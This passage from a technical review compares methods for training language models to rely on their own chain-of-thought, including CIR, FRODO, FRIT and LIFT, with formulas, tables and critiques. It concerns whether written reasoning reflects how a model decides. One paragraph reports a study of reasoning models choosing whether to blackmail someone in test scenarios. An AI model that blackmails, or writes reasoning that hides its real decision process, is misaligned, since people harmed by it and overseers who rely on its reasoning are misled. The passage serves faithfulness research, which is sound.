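where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the log-ratio between two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, "the original answer" and "anything else". For Maya's problem, the divergence is about 0.26 when the cut comes before line 1 and 0.10 when it comes before line 2, so CIR over these two cuts is about 0.18.

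The log-probability drop has no upper limit, so a single extreme case can dominate an average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed 0.69 in natural logarithms. It is positive whether the answer's probability rises or falls, so a misleading line that made 17 less likely would add to CIR.

All of these track the answer the model originally gave. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that one can instead measure a step's importance for reaching the *correct* answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this by rewarding steps that raise the correct answer's log-probability, which suits a method for removing useless steps. But if a faulty step leads the model to a wrong answer, only a measure based on the original answer will show that the model relied on that step.

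### Which model does the scoring

Yu and colleagues compute CIR with the model they are training, so the score reflects how that model currently uses its reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues use a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. This keeps the standard fixed during training, but the score then measures whether the old model's answer depends on the new model's chain. The trained model could therefore start ignoring its reasoning without lowering its score, as long as its chains still influenced the frozen copy's answers.

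When a method prepares its training data in advance, a step that affected the answer when the data was built may no longer affect it after some training. Swaroop and colleagues call this "faithfulness drift" and generate new pairs before each of their three training rounds.

### From a score to an update

Sun and colleagues sample several chains for one question and score them. They then build a preference pair, with the highest-scoring chain as the preferred text and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected text, or they use only the best chain for supervised fine-tuning. LIFT, a method closely related to *FRIT*, also fine-tunes on chains, but it converts the log-probability drops into weights so that some examples and tokens count more.

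Suppose three of eight responses to Maya's question are correct during reinforcement learning. Yu, Chen and colleagues would rank these three by score and add 0.3, 0 and −0.3 to their outcome rewards of 1. Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores, but it keeps the extra reward on the same scale for every question.

Li and colleagues vary the credit between steps of the same response. If a correct response has a positive advantage, steps that score low receive only 50% or 70% of it, depending on the model. If a correct response has a negative advantage because it is too long, steps that score high receive an advantage of zero. They aim to shorten reasoning, and report reducing average response length by up to 62%.

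With a loss term, training works on the answer more directly. Akter and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \,\|\, P_{\text{altered}})$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training error on the correct answer, and the two distributions are the model's answer probabilities after the original and the altered chain. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the two apart. A reward or preference pair mainly changes which chains the model writes. This loss changes how the model's answer responds to a chain that is already there.

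### Why correctness has to be part of the signal

These scores measure how much the answer changes, regardless of whether it was right. If the model had written "12 − 5 = 7" and answered 7, an alteration that changed the answer would earn a high score whether or not 7 was correct. Yu and colleagues note that their extra rewards contain no additional information about the task. The rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero.

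Training without a term for correctness can lower accuracy. In LIFT, Qwen3-8B scored 39.2% on GSM8K when training left out supervision on the answers, compared with 86.7% when training included it at full weight.

The loss of Akter and colleagues also needs such a term for a mathematical reason. If the altered chain lowers the probability of 17 from 0.95 to 0.60, the KL divergence is about 0.33 when we count only "17" and "anything else". If it lowers the probability to 0.01, the divergence is about 4.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The training error on the intact chain is only 0.05, so a large $\lambda$ lets the divergence dominate. Akter and colleagues found that accuracy suffered when $\lambda$ exceeded 1. Their loss also pushes the model away from 17 without specifying another answer. Paul and colleagues specify one by also training the model to give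 the wrong answer that a counterfactual chain supports.

Methods also differ in which responses can earn a reward on top of the outcome reward. Yu and colleagues add CIR or sufficiency of reasoning (SR) to the outcome reward of every response, with a weight of 1, so a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning can earn as much as a correct answer with insufficient reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues give the extra reward only to correct responses. In the example above, the lowest-ranked correct response still earns 0.7 and every wrong one earns 0.

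Training on preference pairs can omit an explicit term for correctness. Both chains in a *FRIT* pair end in the same answer, so the pair doesn't favour one answer over another, and the frozen reference copy limits how far the model drifts. But if the shared answer is wrong, training makes a chain that leads to it more likely.

### What the extra model calls cost

A scoring pass, in which a model reads a finished text and returns the answer's probability, is cheap because the model processes all the tokens at once. Generating text is slower because the model has to produce one token after another. For a chain of $n$ steps, a method that measures probabilities needs the following calls, including one scoring pass for the original chain:

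| Choice | Scoring passes | Text to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate before each step | n + 1 | none |
| Delete each step, keep the later ones | n + 1 | none |
| Alter each step, keep the later ones | n + 1 | n replacement steps |
| Alter each step, regenerate the later ones | n + 1 | n replacement steps, n continuations |
| Reorder the chain m times | m + 1 | none |
| Alter the chain once, keep the rest | 2 | one replacement step |

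A method that counts changed answers needs a short generated answer in place of each scoring pass, and no pass for the original chain.

Regeneration takes 3*n* + 1 calls for a chain of *n* steps, which is 7 for Maya's two lines and 31 for a ten-step chain. The continuations for the ten-step chain total about 45 new steps, 4.5 times the original chain's length. For LIFT, generating 1,000 training examples with Qwen3-8B took about 24 hours, and fine-tuning on them took about ten minutes.

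Reinforcement learning multiplies this computation because it needs scores for new responses at every update. Yu, Chen and colleagues sample 256 responses per update. If all were correct, reordering would take 768 scoring passes, and CIR with ten cuts would take 2,816. Error insertion at five points would take 1,280 rewritten steps and 1,280 continuations, plus the new answers.

Akter and colleagues alter each chain only once, and ordinary training already includes the pass over the original chain, so they need one extra pass. They report a training overhead of 8.7% for their efficient version and 92.5% for the full one. Li and colleagues' method takes the most computation per step because it requires a separate round of training for each one. For each model in their experiments, they scored 1,000 chains this way, trained a separate model to predict which steps would score high, and used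 its predictions during reinforcement learning.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Alteration | Later steps | Measure | Scoring model | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues | replace the whole chain | none left | difference in the answer's score | model in training | preference pairs and loss terms |
| Swaroop and colleagues (*FRIT*) | irrelevant fact | regenerated | changed answer | current model, once per round | preference pairs |
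| LIFT | irrelevant fact | regenerated | log-probability drop | model before training | example and token weights |
| Akter and colleagues | change an operator | kept | KL divergence | model in training | loss term |
| Sun and colleagues | truncation, error, paraphrase or filler | depends on the test | fall in probability | model before training | preference pairs or examples |
| Yu and colleagues (CIR) | truncation | removed | Jensen-Shannon divergence | model in training | reward |
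| Yu, Chen and colleagues | reordering | kept, in a new order | log-probability drop | frozen copy | reward, correct responses only |
| Li and colleagues | suppress a step in the weights | left out | size of log-probability change | original and altered copies | rescaled advantages |

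## How were small models first trained to follow their own reasoning?

Paul and colleagues published FRODO in 2024, before the other methods in the table above. They measured how much twelve language models relied on their reasoning and found large differences across models and tasks. They then trained much smaller models to rely more on their own reasoning.

### Swapping chains between two questions

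The measurement requires pairs of questions with different answers. For StrategyQA and a two-option test of causal understanding, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each question so that its answer changed. For GSM8K, they replaced the numbers automatically. They discarded poor rewrites by hand. A model then wrote a chain of thought for both versions of each question.

Over a whole dataset, the direct effect is the drop in accuracy when only the question is swapped, and the indirect effect is the drop when only the chain is swapped. In both cases, answers are still marked against the original question. If a model gets 80% right with the original chains and 30% with the swapped ones, the indirect effect is 50 percentage points. GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered using their own chains. In a second set of tests, ChatGPT and the other models answered using chains generated by GPT-4.

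| Model | Chains from | StrategyQA: indirect | StrategyQA: direct | GSM8K: indirect | GSM8K: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | itself | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | itself | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | 26.1 | 27.3 | 62.6 | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B (in-context learning) | GPT-4 | 24.9 | 10.0 | 45.6 | 0.9 |
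| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | 21.2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | GPT-4 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-4 | 21.0 | 11.0 | 47.4 | 2.9 |
| Stable Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Flan-Alpaca-11B | GPT-4 | 31.2 | 47.9 | 25.0 | 7.9 |

The evidence is mixed on Paul and colleagues' suggestion that training on human feedback may have discouraged models from using their reasoning. Swapping the chain hardly affected Llama-2-7B-Chat's arithmetic, which fits the suggestion. But ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, which they also class as trained on human feedback, followed swapped chains on GSM8K far more than the base Llama model did. The evidence that instruction tuning helps is somewhat better, because Mistral's instruction-tuned version had an indirect effect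 about 10 points higher on both datasets.

On causal understanding, indirect effects with GPT-4's chains ranged only from −2.3 to 8.5 points. Paul and colleagues point out that the smaller models were close to guessing on this task, so they had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4's chains were also worse on this task, where human reviewers judged 65% of them correct, compared with 94% on StrategyQA and 82% on GSM8K.

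A small indirect effect can also mean that the model detected an error in the swapped steps. On GSM8K, GPT-4 often treated these steps as incorrect and still worked out the right answer, much like the models that *RFEval* penalised for recovering from a planted argument. In other cases, the swapped chain gave no reason to change the answer. One question was whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York City without resting. According to the counterfactual chain, the bird couldn't do it if the distance were more than 15,000 kilometres. That is true, but the real distance is about 7,670 kilometres, so the answer is still yes. Llama-3-70B answered yes, which the paper marks as a failure.

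According to the introduction, GPT-4 changes its answer only 30% of the time when given a counterfactual reasoning chain. That figure matches the average of GPT-4's three indirect effects, but those measure drops in accuracy, not how often the answer changed.

Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the model's parameters are a second mediator between question and answer, and hold them fixed. They use "faithfulness" to mean how reliably a model uses its steps to reach a correct answer. The analysis therefore compares inputs with answers without observing the computation inside the model.

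### One model to write, another to answer

FRODO trains two separate models. The inference module reads the question and writes a chain of thought. The reasoning module reads the question and the chain, and gives the answer.

The correct chains came from an earlier project, which had generated them with GPT-3. For the incorrect ones, the researchers wrote a few examples by hand and prompted a large model to produce more. Some were counterfactual, meaning they could lead to a different answer, and others were irrelevant. This gave 5,492 chains of each kind for StrategyQA and 20,138 for OpenBookQA.

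The writing model first learns to imitate the correct chains through supervised fine-tuning. DPO then trains it to prefer a correct chain $r_w$ over an incorrect chain $r_l$ for the same question $x$. The function $f$ in the DPO loss is

$$f(x, r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(r \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$ is the frozen copy from the end of fine-tuning, and $\beta$, here 0.25, scales the result.

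Paul and colleagues call this an "implicit causal reward", but it involves no causal test of the small model. They decide which chain is better before the answering model reads either. DPO can therefore make the chains more accurate without making the answer depend on them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes a related objection to having an outside judge decide whether an explanation supports the correct answer. It argues that this favours plausible explanations over ones that reflect how the model decided.

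DPO did not guarantee accurate chains either. In one printed sample, the question is whether the Illuminati card game is still popular, and the expected answer is no. The reference chain mentions a 2007 edition. After DPO, the model wrote that the game was discontinued in the 1990s, but FRODO's answer still counted as correct.

### Three losses for the answering model

The answering model trains on correct and counterfactual chains but not on irrelevant ones. If $y_w$ is the correct answer and $y_l$ the answer that the counterfactual chain supports, the losses are

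$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w)$$

$$L_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l)$$

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w) - \log P(y_w \mid x, r_l)]\big)$$

and training minimises a weighted sum of all three. The first is the usual error on the correct answer. The second, the counterfactual loss, trains the model to give the other answer when it reads the other chain. The third, the margin-ranking loss, is the preference objective. It asks for the correct answer to be more probable after the correct chain than after the counterfactual one, by a margin of at least $m$ in log-probability.

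The paper writes the third loss as $\max(0, t \cdot \text{IE} + m)$, where IE is the difference in square brackets and $t$ is a label for the better chain. Minimising this loss increases IE only if $t = -1$, so the version above uses that value. The paper also writes joint probabilities of question, chain and answer, but the answering model takes the question and chain as input, so only the answer's probability matters here.

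One of the paper's questions is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. The correct chain explains that the party isn't registered there and that people who live in England can't vote there, so the answer is no. In the counterfactual chain, the party is registered in the USA and people who live in England can vote there, so the answer is yes. With invented probabilities and a margin of 1, training might change the losses like this:

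| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "no" after the correct chain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "no" after the counterfactual chain | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| $L_{\text{LM}}$ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| $L_{\text{counter}}$ | 1.20 | 0.22 |
| Gap in log-probability | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| $L_{\text{pref}}$ | 0.75 | 0 |

Before training, the model answers "no" whichever chain it is given. With only two options, the counterfactual and margin losses push in the same direction, because making "no" less likely makes "yes" more likely. They differ more on a task with eight options, where both push the model away from the correct answer but only the counterfactual loss pushes it toward a replacement. The counterfactual loss also keeps pushing after the gap is wide enough for the margin loss to stop.

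Both losses train the model to follow a false chain to a false answer, so a perfectly trained answering model will repeat any mistake made by the model that writes the chain. GPT-4 did the opposite when it rejected altered arithmetic.

### Two earlier versions of the idea

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a counterfactual loss before FRODO did. A frozen model with 20 billion parameters wrote a rationale for each answer option, and a T5 model with 220 million parameters was trained to choose between the options. During training, the researchers sometimes hid the rationales or replaced 30% of their tokens with random ones. In those cases, the target was a mixture of the correct answer and a uniform guess instead of full confidence in the correct answer, so the T5 model learned to be less certain without a usable rationale.

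The training had a small effect on how much the model relied on its rationales. When Wang, Chan and colleagues replaced the rationales with ones written for other, randomly chosen questions, the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.6 points, from 61.7% to about 59%. After standard training, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. A model that never saw any rationales scored 58.7%.

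In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a method closer to FRODO's. They asked a large teacher model to justify a randomly chosen wrong answer, then trained a student to give that answer after reading the justification. The training loss is the same as $L_{\text{counter}}$, and Paul and colleagues cite *SCOTT*. The student was a single T5 model with 3 billion parameters that wrote its own rationale before answering.

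They tried to improve the teacher's rationales, because training on rationales unrelated to the answer does not teach a student to use them. In a sample of 100 rationales from GPT-3, 37% did not justify the answer. To fix this, they favoured tokens that were more likely when the teacher was given the correct answer than when it was given a wrong one. Human reviewers judged that 63% of the resulting rationales supported the answer, up from 48%.

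Wang, Wang and colleagues added a keyword to each example marking it as factual or counterfactual, to avoid confusing the student. However, a student could then learn to follow the rationale only when the counterfactual keyword was present. The loss still made students more sensitive to random replacement of half the tokens in their rationales. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, which the researchers attribute to these students being better at answering without the rationale.

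What FRODO added was the margin loss, DPO for the model that writes the chains, and a test based on swapped chains.

### How much more the answers depended on the chain

Paul and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using three random seeds. The four tasks were StrategyQA, QuaRel (two-option questions about how one quantity affects another), OpenBookQA and QASC (eight-option science questions that require combining facts). They compared FRODO with supervised fine-tuning, with and without chains, and with four earlier methods: SCOTT, Rainier, Crystal and MARIO. FRODO was several points more accurate than fine-tuning with chains. Removing DPO or either of the two new losses in the answering model lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average.

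They tested robustness on two of the tasks by giving the 3-billion-parameter models counterfactual chains from GPT-4. The scores are indirect effects, in points:

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with chains | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

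FRODO scored 7.7 points higher on StrategyQA and 2.0 points higher on QuaRel than fine-tuning with reasoning chains, though the paper's introduction gives a single figure of 4.5%. Fine-tuning on chains had already added 12.8 and 9.8 points, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The counterfactual loss contributed more than the margin loss on both tasks. Without the counterfactual loss, FRODO did slightly worse than the baseline on QuaRel.

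Paul and colleagues explain that on multiple-choice tasks the reference chains often contain the answer, and that ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to copy it. A model that copies already depends on its chain, and it would also copy a different answer from a counterfactual chain. This may be why FRODO brought a smaller improvement on QuaRel.

The test also resembles FRODO's training. FRODO was trained to change its answer when given counterfactual chains from a large model, and the baselines were not. A model could also score higher just by answering more questions correctly when given the correct chains. Because GPT-4 supplied the chains, the test covers only the answering model and cannot show whether that model depends on the chains written by FRODO's own reasoning model.

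One printed sample suggests that FRODO sometimes doesn't rely on its written reasoning. A kitten learns that carpet is rougher than skin, and the question is whether scratching carpet generates more or less heat. After DPO, the writing model produced only "When a cat scratches a surface, it generates heat." This doesn't favour either option, but FRODO correctly chose "more heat", so it must have got the answer from the question.

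The paper measures faithfulness with leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). A second model, the simulator, tries to predict FRODO's answers from the question alone and then from the question plus the chain, and the score is the improvement in its accuracy. FRODO scored higher than SCOTT and two chain-of-thought baselines on StrategyQA. However, LAS is closer to a test of whether the chain is enough to predict the answer than of whether the answer depends on the chain, because a chain can help the simulator even if the answer was already fixed when the model wrote the chain. Despite the measure's name, the formula in the paper does not adjust for chains that state the answer outright.

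### The larger model's part, and what later methods changed

FRODO uses a larger model to generate both its correct and its counterfactual chains, and the generated chains can be wrong. For a QASC question about what type of water formation clouds form, the listed answer is "beads", but GPT-3's chain describes rain, another of the options. Training on this example would teach the model to ignore its chain. Paul and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly, though a correct answer does not guarantee correct steps. They list the cost of counterfactual data and the longer training as limitations, and advise extra care when using generated chains for critical decisions.

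*LIFT* (2025) criticises FRODO as hard to scale because it relies on people to filter generated chains, but this seems to confuse two parts of the work. Paul and colleagues describe manually filtering the altered questions for their mediation analysis, whereas they filtered the training data using GPT-3.5's answers. LIFT does remove the need for counterfactual chains from a larger model, because it alters individual steps automatically.

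The split into two models is a more serious limitation. *CASE* (2026) points out that FRODO mainly makes a pipeline consistent, and does not teach a single model to base its answer on its own chain. It also notes that the answering model can still read the question, so it can answer without using the chain. CASE trains one model on counterfactual chains and on biased or empty instructions. When the model answers, an attention mask strengthens the influence of the chain and suppresses that of the question. Even if the mask blocked the question completely, the model would still need the question to write the chain, so it could arrive at an answer first and write a chain that leads to it.

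Other researchers have turned the measurements into training signals. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward chains that help a simulator predict the model's answers to altered questions. This reward is harder to earn by stating the original answer. Having a language model rewrite unfaithful chains made the training five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. Jia and colleagues also measure the direct effect, but estimate it from gradients instead of swapping chains. In one of their reinforcement-learning tasks, the prompt includes a professor's guess that is right 75% of the time, which gives the model an incentive to use the direct path.

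## What is gained by replacing single steps with irrelevant facts?

*FRIT*, which Swaroop and colleagues published in September 2025, makes preference pairs from one model's own chains by replacing single steps with irrelevant facts. Unlike FRODO, it doesn't need a larger model to supply the chains or a second model to answer from them. The gains were small. *LIFT*, a later revision of the paper, kept the irrelevant facts but replaced the preference pairs with weighted fine-tuning, and reported much larger gains.

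### From a chain to a preference pair

Suppose the model has solved Maya's marble problem, and FRIT replaces "20 − 8 = 12" with "6 × 7 = 42" and regenerates the rest. If the answer changes from 17 to 47, the step mattered. If the answer stays at 17, FRIT rewrites the step and tests again, until every step in the chain passes. DPO then uses the finished chain as the preferred text and, as the rejected text, a chain that reaches the same answer but has an irrelevant fact among its steps.

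Testing until a step passes will let some useless steps into the preferred chains, because sampled answers can change by chance. If a useless step has a 20% chance of passing each test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

After training, the share of causally important steps on GSM8K rose from 63.2% to 66.6% for Mistral-7B and from 32.9% to 33.6% for Qwen3-8B. The change for Qwen is within the margin of error.

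### Why the pairs may teach the wrong lesson

DPO rewards any change that makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. The most obvious difference between Maya's two chains is the line about 6 × 7, which has nothing to do with marbles. Before training, the loss on each pair is 0.69, because the model and its frozen reference copy are identical. With β set to 0.1, the value Swaroop and colleagues used for Mistral, the loss falls to 0.05 if the model lowers the log-probability of the irrelevant line by 30 nats and changes nothing else. The model has then learned to avoid a line it would hardly ever have written, and its answers may not depend on its reasoning any more than before.

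The pairs do contain a more useful signal, because the rejected text includes the answer. DPO therefore also makes 17 less probable after a chain containing "6 × 7 = 42", which is the response that FRIT's test checks for. But the answer is only a few tokens long, and once the irrelevant line is improbable enough, little loss remains to change how the model answers.

Sun and colleagues chose both chains in each pair from 40 that the model had written itself, so no inserted fact marked the rejected chain. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the targeted score in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, model and test. This shows that DPO can work with scores of this kind, but it does not prove that the irrelevant facts held FRIT back, because FRIT used different tasks and tests.

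### Labels that go stale

Swaroop and colleagues build new pairs before each round because of "faithfulness drift", which can affect both chains in a pair. Suppose replacing Maya's first line changed the answer when they built the pair, so the chain entered the preferred set. After some training, the model might answer 17 whatever the first line contains, but the pair would still mark that line as important. A rejected chain can also become outdated if the model starts to follow an irrelevant fact that it used to ignore. Building new pairs for each round reduces the problem, but labels can still become outdated within a round.

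Refreshing the labels more often would take a lot of compute. For Qwen3-8B, the full three rounds took roughly 24 hours on four GPUs. DPO on the finished pairs takes only 10 to 15 minutes on two GPUs, so nearly all of the time goes into making and labelling the chains.

LIFT uses the original model to score every step before training and never refreshes these labels. Fine-tuning then makes a single pass through the data. A penalty for departing from the original model limits how outdated the labels can become, but it also limits how much the model can improve.

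### How LIFT scores a step

*LIFT* collects arithmetic equations and facts from Wikidata, a public database, to use as replacements, and groups them by meaning. For each step, it chooses the group closest to the step, then the fact in that group least similar to the step. An arithmetic step should therefore be replaced by unrelated arithmetic. The model then rewrites the fact in the style of the original step.

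The published prompt for this rewriting makes the replacement less clearly irrelevant because it requires the new sentence to explicitly contradict the original step, although none of its 17 worked examples does so. A model that followed this instruction could replace "6 × 7 = 42" with a false statement about 20 − 8, and the test would then measure the effect of inserting an error.

The score of step $i$ is the log-probability drop

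$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer, $r$ the original chain, and $r^{(i)}$ the chain with step $i$ replaced and everything after it regenerated. A score of 2 means that the replacement made the original answer about 7.4 times less probable.

Only altered chains that score between 0.5 and 8 enter the training data, which means the answer has become between 1.6 and about 3,000 times less probable. According to *LIFT*, a score below 0.5 typically means the model ignored the fact or corrected itself, and a score above 8 typically means the text is incoherent. In the earlier table of alterations, Maya's chain recovered from "6 × 7 = 42" with a drop of only 0.11, so the filter would remove it. If the model had instead continued with "42 + 5 = 47" and the probability of 17 had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05, the score would be 2.94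 and the filter would keep the chain.

### Token weights that cancel

The researchers rescale each remaining score to a weight $w$ between 0.05 and 1, and use it to decide how much each token counts in training:

| Part of the text | Weight of each token |
|---|---|
| Question | 0 |
| Reasoning up to and including the inserted fact | 0 |
| Reasoning after the inserted fact | w |
| Answer | ηw |

The zeros keep the model from learning to write irrelevant facts. The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly training emphasises the answer, and ranged from 0.4 to 3 depending on the model and dataset. The loss for one example is

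$$L = \frac{\sum_t \omega_t \ell_t}{\sum_t \omega_t} + \beta\,\frac{\sum_t \omega_t D_t}{\sum_t \omega_t}$$

where $\omega_t$ is the weight of token $t$ from the table and $\ell_t$ is the usual training error on that token. $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the original model's prediction for the token and the current model's. The constant $\beta$ was 0.8 for Mistral and 2.0 for the Qwen models.

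*LIFT* describes these weights as giving priority to high-scoring examples, but the formula does not do this. Every nonzero weight in an example is a multiple of the same $w$. If $R$ is the set of reasoning tokens after the inserted fact and $A$ the set of answer tokens, then

$$\frac{\sum_t \omega_t \ell_t}{\sum_t \omega_t} = \frac{w\left(\sum_{t \in R} \ell_t + \eta \sum_{t \in A} \ell_t\right)}{w\left(|R| + \eta |A|\right)}$$

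and $w$ cancels. It cancels in the KL term too. An example that scored 0.6 therefore counts as much as one that scored 7. Unless the code differs from the formula, the scores determine only which examples enter the training data and which of those include an answer.

### Correct answers after disrupted reasoning

If an example's weight reaches a threshold, the researchers append the correct answer to the altered chain. For Maya's problem, the model would train on a text that goes from "6 × 7 = 42" to "42 + 5 = 47" and ends with the answer 17.

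The continuation in this example teaches the model to let an irrelevant fact mislead its reasoning, but the appended answer conflicts with this by teaching it to ignore that reasoning, which strengthens the direct path from question to answer. The threshold makes the conflict worse when the original answer was correct, because it selects the chains that made that answer least probable. The continuation and the answer can agree when the original answer was wrong and the altered chain happens to lead to the right one, but this is probably uncommon. *LIFT* gives no value for the threshold, so it is unclear how many examples include an appended answer.

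When *CASE* trains a model on a counterfactual chain, it instead uses the answer that the chain supports as the target. It computes the loss on the answer alone, so that the model does not learn to write counterfactual reasoning. For the same marble problem, *CASE* would train the model to answer 47 after "42 + 5 = 47" without training it to write that line.

The appended answers evidently protect accuracy, since Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell so far without supervision on answers. The disrupted continuations seem to do considerable harm by themselves.

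Some of the disruption may come from random sampling rather than the inserted facts. When the Qwen models wrote continuations for the training data, the researchers set the sampling temperature to 1.6 to keep the models from returning to their original answers. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common. These random choices can lead to a wrong answer even when every earlier step is correct. A control would keep the original step, regenerate the rest at the same temperature and subtract the resulting drop. LIFT's scoring procedure has no such control, so a step can get credit for damage that the sampling caused. Mistral's continuations used a temperature of 0.2, so this is less of a concern there.

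### Larger scores on every benchmark

The researchers trained three models on chains from 1,000 questions drawn at random from six datasets. They tested the models on GSM8K, SVAMP (short arithmetic word problems) and StrategyQA, always taking the most probable token. The table gives the average log-probability drop in nats, first for the comparison model and then for the model trained with LIFT.

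| Model | Test | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Regenerated | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.04 → 2.01 | 0.07 → 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | Static | 1.10 → 1.63 | 2.05 → 2.82 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Truncation | 3.95 → 5.32 | 2.91 → 4.55 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Regenerated | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.54 → 0.98 | 0.09 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | Static | 0.43 → 0.75 | 0.36 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
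| Qwen3-8B | Truncation | 3.47 → 4.66 | 1.93 → 3.95 | 0.15 → 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | Regenerated | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.47 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | Static | 0.30 → 0.71 | 0.37 → 0.83 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Truncation | 2.54 → 3.87 | 1.54 → 3.16 | 0.15 → 0.48 |

All 27 comparisons favour LIFT, and accuracy stayed close to the comparison model's in most cases. The paper's most striking figure, a 1,722% increase for Qwen3-4B on StrategyQA, reflects a baseline near zero. In that case, LIFT's drop of 0.58 nats leaves the original answer with 56% of its earlier probability, compared with 97% for the comparison model. In nats, the regenerated gains on StrategyQA (0.36 to 0.65) are no larger than those on the two arithmetic benchmarks (0.44 to 0.97).

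*LIFT* calls the static test more conservative, and the static drop is usually smaller than the regenerated one. Before LIFT, however, Mistral's static drop on SVAMP was 2.05 and its regenerated drop was 1.04. Mistral may often have repaired the solution when it could rewrite the later steps.

These numbers do not show that abandoning DPO improved the method, because FRIT counted changed answers while LIFT measured probabilities. They also used different Mistral models, version 0.1 for FRIT and an instruction-tuned version 0.3 for LIFT. Sun and colleagues used the same chains and tests for both kinds of training, and found that DPO raised faithfulness scores by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.013 for supervised fine-tuning.

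### A test that repeats the training

The regenerated test inserts facts by the same procedure that produced the training data. During training, the model practised continuing from such facts away from the original answer, and the filter removed most cases where it ignored the fact or corrected itself. We would expect that practice to raise the model's score on this test, whether or not the model relies more on the steps it writes for itself. A similar concern applies to reinforcement learning, where Yu, Chen and colleagues found that rewards based on altered information can reduce self-correction.

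There is also evidence that models treat foreign sentences, which they did not generate themselves, differently from their own. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. They inserted sentences meant to discourage these actions, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten or taken from another chain, and others were generated by the model itself when resampled from that point. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. Foreign sentences also changed the final decision much less, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them.

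An irrelevant fact about multiplication is even more obviously out of place than a handwritten sentence about ethics. An untrained model may therefore score low because it ignores text that does not belong, and LIFT may raise the score by weakening this tendency. Resampling would better test the model's own steps, but it has to account for ideas that return after being removed. Macar and colleagues found that models tended to restate a plan after it was removed, but that removing it permanently had a large effect. LIFT regenerates only once, so a step like this could look unimportant because the model restates it.

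Incoherent text can also raise the average. The researchers removed training examples with scores above 8 because such chains are usually gibberish, but they don't mention a similar limit for the evaluation. If training made a model more likely to produce gibberish after an inserted fact, its average would rise.

The static test avoids the second problem because the model writes no new reasoning. But it uses the same inserted facts, so it is not a fully independent check.

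### What the truncation gain adds

The truncation test is the best evidence for LIFT. It inserts nothing, so a learned reaction to irrelevant facts cannot explain a higher score.

LIFT's gains carried over at least to truncation, but training on altered steps does not guarantee this. Sun and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to score higher on error insertion. Its error-insertion score on OpenBookQA nearly doubled, from 0.097 to 0.191, but its truncation score barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.119. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists FRIT among the methods whose gains may not carry over to other measures.

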